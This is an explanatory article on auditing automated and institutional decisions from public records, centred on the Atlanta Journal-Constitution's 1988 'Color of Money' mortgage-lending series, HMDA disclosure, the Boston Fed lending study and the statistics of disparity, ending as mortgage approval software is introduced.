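# Auditing AI systems from public records: the Color of Money method and the limits set by proprietary data

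## How reporters came to audit institutions with data

An outside audit is a test of a system's results by people who neither run the system nor depend on its operator for the data. American newspapers did much to develop the practice. Their reporters took files that governments kept for other purposes, loaded them into a computer and looked for patterns that no single file would show. Using a computer to find stories in data is usually called computer-assisted reporting, or database journalism. Its best-known early success is "The Color of Money", the 1988 series in which the Atlanta Journal-Constitution used federal mortgage records to compare lending in Black and white neighborhoods.

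Software now makes or shapes many of the decisions that reporters used to study in paper records, such as who gets a loan, who gets a job interview and whose benefit claim is investigated. Whether reporters can use the old method to detect a biased or harmful AI system depends a good deal on who holds the records. A public record is information that someone must publish by law or that a government body must release on request. Proprietary data is data that a company holds and may lawfully refuse to release. The Atlanta series relied on public records, but most of the data that would settle a question about a chatbot is proprietary.

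### From a riot survey to matched databases

Philip Meyer, a Washington correspondent for the Knight newspapers, spent the academic year 1966–67 on a fellowship at Harvard. The graduate seminar he wanted was too advanced, so he joined sophomores in a research methods course. He recalled that each student got three minutes' worth of an IBM 7090's core memory. When a riot broke out in Detroit in July 1967, Knight sent Meyer to help its paper there, the Free Press. Afterward, he proposed a scientific survey of residents of the riot area.

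Meyer described the method in Nieman Reports (1968). The survey team drew a probability sample, which gave every Black resident of the riot area aged 15 or over an equal chance of an interview. Interviewers worked from assigned addresses and followed a fixed procedure for choosing a person in each household, so that their preferences could not shape the sample. They put the same multiple-choice questions to 437 people, and a computer sorted the admitted rioters from everyone else. People from the North were three times as likely to have rioted as migrants from the South, which contradicted the popular theory that the rioters were displaced Southerners whom the city could not absorb. Unemployment predicted rioting, but education and income were weak predictors. The whole project took three weeks. The findings rest on only about fifty admitted rioters, a little over 11 percent of respondents.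 Another quarter refused to answer the riot question.

In his 1973 book *Precision Journalism*, Meyer urged reporters to use the methods of social science. He never thought the computer was what mattered, and he told Sullivan (2001) in an interview in *Reporting with Computers* that his farming cousins did not advertise "computer-assisted soybeans".

A reporter auditing an institution needs data that the institution or its regulator has already made, whereas a survey creates its own. Under the federal Freedom of Information Act, in force from 1967, reporters could file freedom of information requests, which are legal demands that a government body release records it holds. Columbia Journalism Review's *Actually, it's about Ethics, AI, and Journalism* (2019) ties the spread of precision journalism partly to that law. Even with access to records, the early work was slow. For a 1973 series on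 Philadelphia's criminal courts, Donald Barlett and James Steele of the Inquirer gathered more than 100,000 pieces of information by hand before anyone could put them on punch cards.

By the 1980s governments kept many of their files on magnetic tape, so reporters could analyze those records without copying them by hand. In 1986 Elliot Jaspin of the Providence Journal-Bulletin matched Rhode Island's school bus drivers against records of felonies and bad driving, according to Columbia Journalism School's *A Brief History of Computers and Journalists*. Matching means finding the same person in two files that weren't designed to be combined. Jaspin found that the state routinely certified drivers with long records of violations, including some convicted of crimes such as drug dealing. The catalogue of Investigative Reporters and Editors, a journalists' association, lists the story as the first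 of its kind (IRE, 1987).

Jaspin and a programmer, Daniel Woods, then wrote NineTrack Express, which moved data from government tapes to a personal computer. Reporters no longer had to wait for time on a mainframe, as Brant Houston recounts in *Fifty Years of Journalism and Data*, a history for the Global Investigative Journalism Network. In 1989 the Atlanta series won a Pulitzer Prize and Jaspin opened the Missouri Institute for Computer-Assisted Reporting, which became the National Institute, or NICAR, in 1994. Corcoran (1991), in *Power Journalists*, called 1989 the watershed year. In one of her examples, David Burnham and Susan Long analyzed the Internal Revenue Service's own data and found that tax compliance had stayed about the same since 1969. The agency had claimed throughout the 1980s that underpayment was rising steeply.

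### When the decision-maker is a program

In the 2010s, reporters began to apply these methods to software. Nicholas Diakopoulos, a scholar of computational journalism, described the approach in Columbia Journalism Review's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014). A reporter who cannot read a program's code can still vary its inputs, observe its outputs and form a theory of the rule it follows. The Wall Street Journal did this with online shops by loading their pages from many simulated locations. At Staples, the distance to a rival's store explained about 90 percent of the pattern in prices.

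Diakopoulos found that more often only the outputs are visible. News organizations in New York used the state's freedom of information law to get the scores that a statistical model had assigned to teachers, but they could not see the data behind the scores. Asking for the program itself may not help either, because Exemption 4 of the federal Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets, and agencies can invoke it to withhold software they bought from a contractor.

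Social scientists came to the same problem from a different tradition, the audit study. Economists at the US housing department developed this type of field experiment in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination by landlords, and *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) starts from it. In a common version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés, randomly assigning each employer one under the name Emily or Lakisha. Since the name is the only systematic difference, it is the only likely explanation for a gap in replies.

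Sandvig and colleagues proposed five ways to adapt auditing to online platforms. A code audit examines the program itself, but it may miss misbehavior that occurs only with particular data. A noninvasive user audit collects what ordinary users saw, through a survey or shared search results. A scraping audit sends a platform repeated automated queries. In a sock puppet audit, researchers build fake accounts that differ in the trait under test, and a crowdsourced audit uses real people as the testers instead. User surveys and scraping involve no random assignment, so if poorer users get worse search results, there could be many causes. The sock puppet and crowdsourced designs can isolate a cause. In 2014, however, Sandvig and colleagues thought that fake accounts and scraping might well break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law against unauthorized access to computers, and they preferred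 the crowdsourced design.

None of these designs relies on a file of past decisions that a company must publish by law. Where such a file exists, it covers real decisions about thousands of people, and an auditor can use it without anyone's cooperation. But as with surveys and scraping, the auditor cannot send the same applicant back with a different race, because the decisions have already been made.

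### What an outside audit needs

Five things have to be in hand before a difference between groups can count as good evidence about a system.

1. A record of each outcome. The auditor has to know what happened to everyone the system dealt with, including people who never complained. Even the definition of an outcome can start a fight. When the Boston Globe reported that six politically connected lawyers got favorable results in 80 percent of their cases, a court-appointed investigator disputed how the paper had counted acquittals, Corcoran reported. The Globe stood by its analysis.

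2. The group each person belongs to. Many files have no field for race or sex, and the auditor then has to ask people or make an estimate from something like a name or an address. There must also be enough people from each group, since a sample with few poor users will not reveal much about how a platform treats the poor.

3. A denominator, meaning the total against which the auditor counts cases: applications, miles driven, conversations. It has to be the right total. The Kansas City Star compared deaths from AIDS among Catholic priests with deaths in the general population. Priests are all men, and men had a much higher death rate from AIDS than women, so Meyer, speaking to Sullivan, called the comparison spurious. The Star did print the comparison with other men, but deep in the story.

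4. The factors that may legitimately explain a difference. After Hurricane Andrew, Steve Doig of the Miami Herald showed that newer houses had suffered more damage than older ones, and traced this to slack enforcement of the building code. Meyer admired the work but noted that it did not control for wind speed. If newer houses tended to stand where the wind was strongest, some of the damage had nothing to do with the code.

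5. Proof that the system in question produced the outcome. A score may only advise an official, who then decides. Software can also behave differently in a test than in use. Michael Keller of The Daily Beast wanted to know which sensitive words an iPhone would refuse to correct, and queried the phone's programming interface for the answer. Some words that the interface left alone were corrected on the phone when a person typed them, so Keller had to write scripts that imitated a human typing.

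### Reading a gap between groups

A disparity is a measured difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected trait. A large disparity can arise without any disparate treatment.

This lender never looks at an applicant's group. It denies 5% of applicants with high credit scores and 25% of those with low scores. It receives 1,000 applications each from groups A and B. High scorers make up 80% of the applicants in group A, compared with 40% in group B.

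| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with high scores | 800 | 400 |
| Denials among them (5%) | 40 | 20 |
| Applicants with low scores | 200 | 600 |
| Denials among them (25%) | 50 | 150 |
| All denials | 90 (9%) | 170 (17%) |

The gap is 8 percentage points even though the lender treated everyone alike. An auditor without credit scores would see only the bottom row. The score is then an omitted variable, a factor that affected the decision but is missing from the auditor's data. An auditor with the scores could control for them by comparing denial rates among applicants with similar scores, 5% against 5% and 25% against 25%, and would find no gap. Omitted variables can also hide unequal treatment. If group B had better scores and the lender still denied 9% of each group, the equal totals would conceal harsher treatment of B.

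Reporters can easily mistake one variable for another that correlates with it. During the 2012 presidential campaign, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica collected thousands of the Obama campaign's emails and surveyed recipients to learn how the campaign tailored its messages. In one case, it reported that the campaign was targeting people by age. ProPublica's journalists learned after the election, an editor told Columbia Journalism Review, that the campaign had used donation history, which correlated with age.

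Audits often report their results as an odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. In the example, the odds of denial are 90 to 910 in group A, or about 0.10, and 170 to 830 in group B, or about 0.20. The odds ratio is 2.07, but B's applicants are only 1.89 times as likely to be denied (17 divided by 9). The two figures are close here because denials are rare. If the lender denied 50% of A and 80% of B, the odds would be 1 and 4 and the odds ratio 4, although B's applicants would be 1.6 times as likely to be denied. A headline that presents an odds ratio as "times as likely" therefore exaggerates the gap. Odds ratios are common because they are produced by logistic regression, the standard method for controlling for many factors when the outcome is yes or no.

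So far the credit score has been an innocent explanation, but the same numbers could have a different history. Suppose that 800 of group B's 1,000 applicants would repay as reliably as the high scorers in group A, but that for years lenders refused half of those 800 the accounts on which people build a credit score. Those 400 now have low scores because of the earlier refusals. If the lender judged group B on its real likelihood of repaying, it would deny 90 applicants instead of 170. An auditor who controls for the score will still find the same denial rates in both groups, 5% for high scorers and 25% for low scorers, and will report that nothing is wrong, because the control hides the harm done by the earlier refusals.

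The table can't show which of these two histories happened. Lenders' repayment records might, because in the second history the low scorers in group B who do get loans should repay better than the low scorers in group A. Outsiders usually don't have those records.

The law calls this kind of harm disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule burdens one protected group more than others without sufficient justification. The argument over the invented lender would therefore depend on whether the score predicts repayment well enough to justify its effect. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had included an "effects test" since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's analysis *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that removes the test and declares that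 the act does not recognize disparate-impact liability. According to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, from the law firm Husch Blackwell, the rule took effect on July 21, and most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it.

The courts may yet reverse this. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's own disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). For now, the bureau reads the federal credit act to mean that a statistical gap matters only as a possible sign of disparate treatment.

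## The Color of Money: Atlanta mortgage records, 1988

On May 1, 1988, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that white people got five times as many home loans from the city's banks and savings and loans as Black people of the same income. (A savings and loan takes deposits, as a bank does, but lends mostly for housing.) Bill Dedman, a reporter at the paper, spent five months on the series. Federal regulators later did their own calculation and also got a ratio of five to one. But Dedman had counted loans to neighborhoods rather than to individual people, and the data left out the companies that made more than half of Atlanta's home-purchase loans.

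### What lenders had to disclose

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA) grew out of a fight over redlining, which means refusing to lend in a neighborhood because of who lives there or how old its houses are. Community groups complained that banks took deposits from older city neighborhoods and lent the money elsewhere. To prove it, they had to search county property records by hand, and critics could easily challenge the results, according to Fishbein and Essene's *The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act at Thirty-Five* (2010). The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated savings and loans, already had the power to demand better figures, but its chairman told a House subcommittee that it had not done so.

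Lenders and regulators opposed the bill. It passed the Senate 47 to 45 and the House 177 to 147. By then its sponsors had dropped two provisions that would have helped Dedman thirteen years later. One would have covered mortgage companies that take no deposits, and the other would have required lenders to disclose the race and income of loan applicants.

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act required each lender to publish, every year, the number and dollar amount of the home loans it had made in each census tract, a statistical area of a few thousand people. Lenders did not have to publish how many people had applied, how many they had turned down, or the race of anyone involved. At first, anyone who wanted the figures had to get paper copies from each lender. Amendments in 1980 required the Financial Institutions Examination Council, a federal body, to compile the reports for whole metropolitan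 areas. The act was temporary until February 1988, when an amendment made it permanent and widened its coverage, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (1988).

Dedman used the Freedom of Information Act to get the council's compiled reports on computer tape. They covered every bank, savings and loan and large credit union in metropolitan Atlanta from 1981 through 1986. The reports covered 82,610 home-purchase loans and 26,721 home-improvement loans, worth $6.2 billion in total.

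### From 332 tracts to 64

The newspaper published its method alongside the first day's stories, in Dedman's *How study of home loans in metro Atlanta was carried out* (1988). Calvin Bradford and Charles Finn, researchers at the University of Minnesota, developed most of the method and did some of the computer work. They and the newspaper's staff matched the loans, tract by tract, with the 1980 census, which supplied the race and income figures that HMDA lacked. They then excluded most of the area's 332 tracts, because a raw comparison of white and Black Atlanta would mostly have measured differences other than race.

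The team classed a tract as white or non-white only if at least 80 percent of its residents belonged to that group, and classed the rest as "integrated". It then compared each tract's median household income with the metropolitan median of $18,355. It dropped tracts above 122 percent of that figure, because no non-white tract had an income that high, and tracts below 70 percent, because many households there could not have afforded a house with a loan from any lender. The team split the remaining range, $12,849 to $22,393, into three bands to compare tracts with similar incomes.

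New housing also complicated the comparison, because a tract full of new houses gets many purchase loans whatever lenders think of its residents, and most of Atlanta's fast-growing tracts were white. The team excluded any tract where the number of single-family homes had grown by 10 percent or more between 1980 and 1987, which narrowed the gap. It also excluded six tracts that had lost houses (most of them around the airport), 22 with fewer than 500 owner-occupied homes, and 33 in outlying counties with no growth figures.

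Sixty-four tracts remained, of which 39 were white, 14 Black and 11 integrated. The 109,000 loans the paper cited were therefore the total for the whole metropolitan area, and its comparison of white and Black neighborhoods used only the loans in these tracts.

Finally, because a tract with more houses will get more loans, the team estimated how many buildings in each tract could carry an ordinary home mortgage. It counted each household in a detached house or condominium as one structure, halved the number of households in duplexes, and divided the number in three- and four-unit buildings by 3.5. A tract with 900 households in detached houses, 100 in duplexes and 70 in the larger buildings would have 900 + 50 + 20 = 970 eligible structures. The team then divided loans by eligible structures to get a rate per 1,000 structures that it could compare across tracts.

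*A tale of two neighborhoods, one black and one white* (Dedman, 1988) applies the calculation to two neighborhoods in DeKalb County. Gresham Park was 88 percent minority, and the area around McLendon Elementary School was 7 percent minority. Gresham Park had the higher median income and the newer houses. Over six years, banks and savings and loans made 25 purchase loans in Gresham Park, which had 1,728 structures, or 14 loans per 1,000 structures. They made 176 in the McLendon area, which had 1,438 structures, or 122 per 1,000, more than eight times Gresham Park's rate.

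Across all the middle-income tracts, the gap was smaller but growing. The lead story, Dedman's *Atlanta blacks losing in home loans scramble* (1988), reported that white tracts got 3.2 times as many loans per 1,000 structures as comparable Black tracts in 1981, 4.0 times as many in 1984, 4.7 in 1985 and 5.4 in 1986. Integrated tracts always fell between the two.

### The bankers' replies

Bank executives did not dispute the lending figures. Frank Burke, the chairman of Bank South, called them "damning" and "mind-boggling". But he and other executives thought factors other than race could explain them. The federal data lacked most of the factors they proposed, so Dedman needed a second set of records to test their explanations. Real Estate Data Inc. had compiled sales from county files, listing the buyer, seller, lender and loan amount for each, and the DeKalb Board of Realtors gave the paper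 access to these records. The paper analyzed 1986 sales in 23 neighborhoods, including 16 of the 64 in the main study.

Several bankers said that more homes sold in white areas. In the 16 neighborhoods, homes did sell twice as often in white areas as in Black ones, which could explain a twofold difference in lending but not the difference in who made the loans. Banks and savings and loan associations made 35 percent of the home loans in middle-income white areas and 9 percent in middle-income Black areas. Income did not explain this gap either. Even the white neighborhoods below the study's income range got 31 percent of their loans from these lenders, while Black neighborhoods with incomes above the metropolitan median got 17 percent.

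A spokesman for Trust Company Bank blamed the housing in Black areas, saying much of it was substandard and needed work before it could qualify for a mortgage. Dedman had no inspection data to test this claim. An executive at Citizens Trust, a Black-owned bank that lent mostly in Black neighborhoods, disagreed. In 1986, Citizens Trust's real estate borrowers defaulted less often than those of any other American bank of similar size. That is some evidence that a careful lender could find good loans there, though the default rate doesn't include applicants Citizens Trust turned away.

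To check whether Black buyers were not applying for loans, the newspaper asked all 88 institutions in the study for their applications by race. Only the two largest savings institutions in Georgia agreed.

| | White applicants | Rejected | Black applicants | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Federal, 1987 | 4,990 | 241 (4.8%) | 238 | 51 (21.4%) |
| Fulton Federal, 1985–87 | 12,543 | 1,301 (10.4%) | 1,022 | 363 (35.5%) |

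Black applicants were 4.4 times as likely as white applicants to be rejected at Georgia Federal and 3.4 times as likely at Fulton Federal. The figures also support the bankers, since few Black people applied. They don't include applicants' debts or credit histories, and the two lenders that volunteered their records may not resemble the 86 that refused.

A shortage of applications does not necessarily clear the lenders either. Real estate agents in Black neighborhoods told Dedman that they often did not send buyers to banks, because the banks had not been responsive and never asked for the business. Almost all the offices where the largest institutions took home loan applications were in mainly white areas. An audit of applicants alone would miss anyone whom the lenders' own habits kept from applying.

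### The lenders outside the data

The bankers' last objection was that HMDA omitted loans from mortgage companies, including those the banks owned. All but one bank declined to supply that information. The sales records suggest that it would not have helped their case. Bank-owned companies made 20 percent of the mortgage-company loans in white middle-income areas, but 3 percent of those in Black middle-income areas.

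Independent mortgage companies were a more serious gap. Together with life insurers, private individuals and the bank-owned companies, they made more than half of the area's home-purchase loans. George Benston, a finance professor at Emory University, raised this problem in *Charges of redlining have little foundation in fact* (1988), which the paper published that June. He counted about 518 companies offering mortgages in the Atlanta area, of which 101 reported under HMDA. If other lenders served Black neighborhoods well, a low count of bank loans would show only that banks had lost business to them.

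The gap in lending between Gresham Park and McLendon was much wider among banks and savings and loans than among all lenders combined. In 1986 and 1987, buyers took out 136 purchase loans from lenders of every kind in Gresham Park and 170 in McLendon. That is 79 loans per 1,000 structures in Gresham Park and 118 in McLendon, or 1.5 times as many. Banks and savings and loans made 4 percent of the loans in Gresham Park and 31 percent in McLendon, or roughly 5 loans and 53. Per 1,000 structures, they made about twelve times as many loans in McLendon. People in Gresham Park could evidently get mortgages, but they got nearly all of them from other kinds of lenders.

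Whether this hurt borrowers depends on the terms of their loans. Dedman reported, citing lenders, that mortgage and finance companies commonly charged higher rates, but he had no loan-by-loan prices for Atlanta. Benston cited studies of other cities that compared interest rates, down payments and maturities, adjusting for borrowers' incomes and the type of property. They found no significant difference between supposedly redlined areas and favored ones, except that some central-city loans had to be repaid sooner. Benston also argued that a bank that turns away good borrowers loses them to a competitor, at its stockholders' expense.

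That argument holds only if the competitor's loan is as good, and nobody had checked this in Atlanta. Benston's other explanation is more persuasive. Mortgage companies specialized in loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which required only a small down payment and so suited buyers with little savings. In 1984 the median white household had a net worth of $39,135, against $3,397 for the median Black household, so two families with equal incomes could need different loans. A bank that chose not to offer FHA loans, as some did, could treat every applicant alike and still lend very little in Black neighborhoods, which may be disparate impact.

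### Neighborhoods are not borrowers

The series opened with a sentence comparing white people with "blacks of the same income". Three days later, The Atlanta Constitution's editorial *If it's not redlining, prove it* (1988) repeated the claim as fact. Dedman's data could not support it, because HMDA gave only the location of a loan, with no information about the borrower, and the census described a tract's residents without showing which of them had bought houses.

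In a hypothetical example, two tracts have 1,000 households each. One is 80 percent white and gets 50 loans, and the other is 80 percent Black and gets 10. If Black and white households in each tract get loans in proportion to their numbers, white households get 42 loans and Black households get 18. Each race has 1,000 households across the two tracts, so white households get loans at 2.3 times the rate of Black households. If white newcomers instead get all 60 loans, Black households get none. In both cases, an auditor with only the tract totals would see a five-to-one ratio between the tracts.

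The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring facts about individuals from group averages. Federal Reserve economists who analyzed HMDA data in 1983 warned of this risk, since loans in a tract the census identified as Black might have gone to white buyers who were gentrifying it.

The income measure has the same weakness. The study matched tracts on the median income of everyone who lived there in 1979, but the people who bought houses there between 1981 and 1986 could have been richer or poorer than their neighbors. Dedman established that banks and savings and loans made about five times as many home-purchase loans per 1,000 structures in middle-income white tracts as in Black tracts of similar income. This is strong evidence about where these institutions did business, but it doesn't measure a Black applicant's chance of getting a loan.

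### Regulators check the numbers

In May 1988, William Proxmire, the senator who had introduced HMDA, asked four federal agencies to investigate the statistics. All four relied on an analysis by Glenn Canner, an economist at the Federal Reserve. In Dedman's *Federal study finds bias in lending across nation* (1988), Canner called the newspaper's method "basically accurate" but did not think anyone could look at the numbers and "conclude discrimination per se". He was not surprised by the gap because he had seen similar ones in dozens of cities.

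Canner and his colleague Robert Avery had written the 1983 study that warned about gentrifying buyers. The Federal Reserve had never published it, but Dedman obtained it through another freedom of information request and described it in *Atlanta among 20 worst cities in loan inequities* (1988). The study ranked 100 metropolitan areas by how strongly race appeared to influence lending in 1981, after adjusting for factors such as household income and housing values. Atlanta came 19th, though the two economists found only "mild evidence" of discriminatory behavior across the areas they studied. Lenders in every metropolitan area had to file the same reports, so anyone could repeat the Atlanta method elsewhere. The Detroit Free Press ran a nearly identical study of Detroit and found that the ratio had risen from 1.5 in 1981 to 3.1 in 1986.

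The agencies' letters to Proxmire came out in September. Dedman reported in *Feds* (1988) that they confirmed the five-to-one ratio for home-purchase loans but not for home-improvement loans. Lenders had reported more home-improvement loans in middle-income Black neighborhoods than in white ones, though the agencies cautioned that this count was unreliable because lenders were often unsure whether to include home equity lines of credit. Still, the paper's opening claim about "home loans" was broader than its evidence.

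The agencies rejected one of the paper's estimates outright, saying there was not enough data to make it. Dedman had estimated that banks returned 9 cents of each dollar deposited by Black customers as home loans in Black neighborhoods, and 15 cents of each dollar deposited by white customers as home loans in white neighborhoods. No lender had disclosed its deposits by race, so he had divided the average amount of bank lending per house in the Atlanta tracts by national averages for household deposits, $3,734 for Black households and $17,812 for white ones. The division gives 9.1 and 13.7 cents, so the published 15 cents was too high.

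The agencies would not say what caused the gap. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, wrote that the statistics "do not prove or disprove" racial discrimination, according to excerpts in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Federal bank regulators respond to 'The Color of Money'* (1988). He added that banks could win more business in Black middle-income areas if they marketed more aggressively, and that refusing to offer FHA loans seemed to make them less likely to lend in certain places. Robert Clarke, the Comptroller of the Currency, thought that perhaps only testing could detect discrimination. The testers would be Black and white applicants with identical finances, as in the audit studies of landlords. None of the agencies proposed running such tests.

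One letter, from the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, contained new evidence that Atlanta's savings and loans had rejected Black applicants at 1.8 to 3.7 times the white rate from 1981 to 1987. The Board's chairman, Danny Wall, attributed much of the gap in lending to a lack of demand, since just under 5 percent of applications came from Black applicants. The Board had held these figures all along. The newspaper had asked 88 lenders for this kind of data, and only two provided it.

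### From loans made to applications refused

Southern Exposure's *The Color of Money* (1988) reports that within two weeks of the series, Atlanta's largest banks promised $65 million in low-interest loans for the mostly Black Southside without waiting for regulators, and that the city's Black ministers thought this was too little. By October the promise had grown to $72 million, and the lenders had closed or tentatively approved 638 loans worth $28.4 million, about two-thirds of them to Black borrowers. In Dedman's *Banks' business brisk in new home loans, but regulators wary* (1988), some Federal Reserve officials warned that the banks had loosened their credit rules and were inviting defaults. They also objected that selling the loans at a loss reinforced the idea that nobody could lend to Black customers at a profit.

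Dedman next sought the application data. Civil rights groups had sued the bank regulators in 1976 for failing to enforce the fair-lending laws, and in the settlements three agencies agreed to collect data on applications by race, sex and marital status. Two of them stopped when their agreements expired. Because its agreement had no end date, the Bank Board kept collecting the records and storing them in a computer, but it never analyzed them. Dedman requested the files under the Freedom of Information Act and published the results in *Blacks turned down for home loans from S&Ls twice as often* (January 1989).

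The files summarized 10 million applications to about 3,100 savings institutions between 1983 and mid-1988. The institutions rejected 23.7 percent of Black applicants and 11.1 percent of white applicants. Black applicants were also more likely to withdraw or to get no decision, so 50 percent of them received loans, compared with 65 percent of white applicants. Because the records gave applicants' race, Dedman no longer had to infer it from the neighborhood.

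The new analysis also found that in 85 of the 100 largest metropolitan areas, high-income Black applicants fared worse than low-income white applicants in at least one of five years. That is a lenient test, because a city may have few high-income Black applicants and one bad year may be chance. In 35 areas it happened in at least three of the five years, which is harder to attribute to chance. Dedman stated that the records did not include applicants' debts or credit histories and did not by themselves prove discrimination.

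The second study mattered more in Congress than the first. According to Fishbein and Essene, it helped convince HMDA's supporters that it was time to ask for more disclosure. Representatives Joseph Kennedy and Henry Gonzalez attached an amendment to the bill that became the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery and Enforcement Act of 1989. The amendment lost in committee, then narrowly passed the House, and the Senate's negotiators accepted it with slight changes. Lenders now had to report each application separately, with the applicant's race, sex and income and the lender's decision. The reporting rules also covered independent mortgage companies. The U.S. Code (2010) defines "other lending institutions" as anyone "engaged for profit in the business of mortgage lending". The sponsors of the original bill had wanted both changes in 1975.

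Regulators released the first results in October 1991, covering more than 6.4 million applications from the previous year. The Los Angeles Times reported in *High Minority Mortgage Denial Rates Found* (1991) that lenders had denied 33.9 percent of Black applicants for conventional mortgages and 14.4 percent of white applicants. In the highest income group the rates were 21.4 and 8.5 percent, so income did not explain the gap. In Atlanta, the denial rates for all home-purchase loans, including government-backed ones, were 26.5 and 10.5 percent. John LaWare, a governor of the Federal Reserve, called the differences worrisome but said they might reflect "something else", such as credit history. The amendment did not require lenders to report credit histories, and the same omission came up again in later disputes over mortgage approval software.

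### Inside one lender's files

The Justice Department could obtain loan application files that the newspaper could not. By April 1989 it was investigating all 64 banks and savings and loans in metropolitan Atlanta, and in September 1992 it sued one of them, Decatur Federal. The Department of Justice (1992) described the suit as the government's first against a mortgage lender for a pattern or practice of discrimination. Its staff had analyzed more than 4,000 of the lender's application files, which contained the variables whose absence had limited every earlier study. After adjusting for income, credit history, debt and other underwriting factors, they found that race still had a significant effect on Decatur Federal's decisions.

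Part of the complaint concerned people who never applied. The department alleged that the lending area Decatur Federal drew in 1979 largely followed railroad lines that had historically separated Black and white neighborhoods, and so excluded more than three-quarters of Fulton County's Black residents. Decatur Federal's salespeople rarely called on Black real estate agents. In 1989, only 95 of its 1,410 mortgages were insured by the FHA or guaranteed by the Veterans Administration. Among all lenders, those two types made up 47.9 percent of home-purchase loans in majority-Black tracts.

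Decatur Federal settled the same day and agreed to pay $1 million to 48 rejected Black applicants. It "categorically denies" the allegations in the Department of Justice's *Consent Decree* (1992), and because there was no trial, no court tested the department's statistics. The finding covers only one of 64 lenders. It is still the best evidence that part of the Atlanta gap came from disparate treatment, and the department needed legal power over the lender's own files to produce it.

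The neighborhood gap hardly closed. The geographers Elvin Wyly and Steven Holloway repeated the comparison with HMDA data from 1992 to 1996. In *"The Color of Money" revisited* (1999), they found that banks and other deposit-taking lenders made 4.2 times as many conventional purchase loans per owner-occupied home in middle-income white neighborhoods as in middle-income Black ones, down from 5.2 times a decade earlier. The gap was smaller among lenders that took no deposits, particularly for FHA loans, though they worried about abuses in that part of the market.

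Holloway and Wyly (2001), in *"The Color of Money" Expanded*, used the application records that Dedman had lacked in 1988 to model the chance that a lender would deny an application. They found that the effect of the applicant's race varied with the race and income of the neighborhood. The pattern was at least partly consistent with redlining of Black neighborhoods, with lenders shutting Black buyers out of white suburbs, and with side effects of programs meant to expand minority homeownership.

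## Mortgage approval software: what one withheld variable changes

The 1989 expansion of HMDA did not cover applicants' debts or credit histories, so lenders could attribute any gap in denials to data that outsiders lacked. Three groups have tested that explanation. In the early 1990s, the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked lenders for the missing information. In 2021, The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, used a public file that by then included applicants' debts but still left out their credit scores. Economists in the Federal Reserve System used the confidential version, which included credit scores, and found a much smaller gap than The Markup had.

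### Boston asks its lenders

In 1990, Boston-area lenders rejected about 30 percent of Black and Hispanic mortgage applicants and 11 percent of white applicants. In *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992) examined how much of this difference would remain after accounting for the information lenders had. They asked the area's 131 most active lenders for 38 financial, credit and employment variables on every Black and Hispanic applicant and on a random sample of white applicants. The final sample had more than 700 minority applicants and 2,300 white applicants, all seeking conventional home-purchase loans, meaning loans without government insurance.

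The Boston Fed was not these lenders' main regulator, so its researchers could not open the loan files. Browne and Tootell (1995), two members of the team, later explained that the lenders filled in the variables themselves. The lenders had some reason to be accurate, because the Boston Fed had told them that their regulators might get the data.

The new variables partly supported the lenders' position. Minority applicants had less wealth and weaker credit histories, and they wanted to borrow more relative to the value of the house. Controlling for these factors cut the gap in rejection rates from 18 percentage points to just over 8, according to a summary by the Boston Fed (2020). Lenders rejected 28 percent of minority applicants, but would have rejected only 20 percent of white applicants with the same characteristics. The 1992 version of the study started from white applicants instead.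 Lenders rejected 11 percent of them, and would have rejected 17 percent of minority applicants with the same characteristics. This gap is smaller, at 6 points, because applicants with stronger finances are less likely to be rejected to begin with.

Browne and Tootell thought the effect of race came from loan officers' judgment. Most applicants of any race fell short of some guideline, so officers had to decide which faults to overlook. A regulator who reads rejected files one at a time will nearly always find a fault that could justify the rejection, and the pattern appears only across many files. Browne and Tootell estimated that lenders had turned down fewer than 10 percent of minority applicants because of race.

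Critics attacked the study's variables, its statistical model and errors in its data. Browne and Tootell rejected these criticisms, but they were defending their own work. Critics could rerun the analysis because the Boston Fed had released the data in 1993, leaving out the fields that could identify lenders or applicants.

The most persistent objection concerned defaults. Brimelow and Spencer argued in 1993 that if lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard, those who got loans should default less often than white borrowers. They pointed out that foreclosure rates were similar in Boston's white and minority neighborhoods.

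Black and white borrowers can default at the same average rate even when a lender holds Black applicants to a stricter standard. In a made-up example, a lender accepts white applicants whose risk of default is 4 percent or less, but accepts Black applicants only up to 3 percent. Half the white applicants have a risk of 1 percent and half a risk of 4 percent, so the lender accepts them all and they default at an average rate of 2.5 percent. Among Black applicants, 20 percent have a risk of 1 percent, 60 percent a risk of 3 percent and 20 percent a risk of 4 percent. The lender rejects those at 4 percent, and the Black borrowers it accepts also default at an average rate of 2.5 percent.

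Like the Atlanta data, the foreclosure figures described neighborhoods rather than individual borrowers. This was another weakness, because more than half the minority applicants in the Boston study planned to buy in mainly white areas.

### Software makes a recommendation

Much of the judgment that worried Browne and Tootell soon moved into software. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, companies that the federal government founded to encourage homeownership, introduced programs that assess mortgage applications. The two companies buy about half of all American mortgages, so lenders have a strong reason to use the programs. At the launch, a Freddie Mac vice president told The New York Times that replacing human judgment with a database could avoid discrimination, according to The Markup's main story, which News 12 republished.

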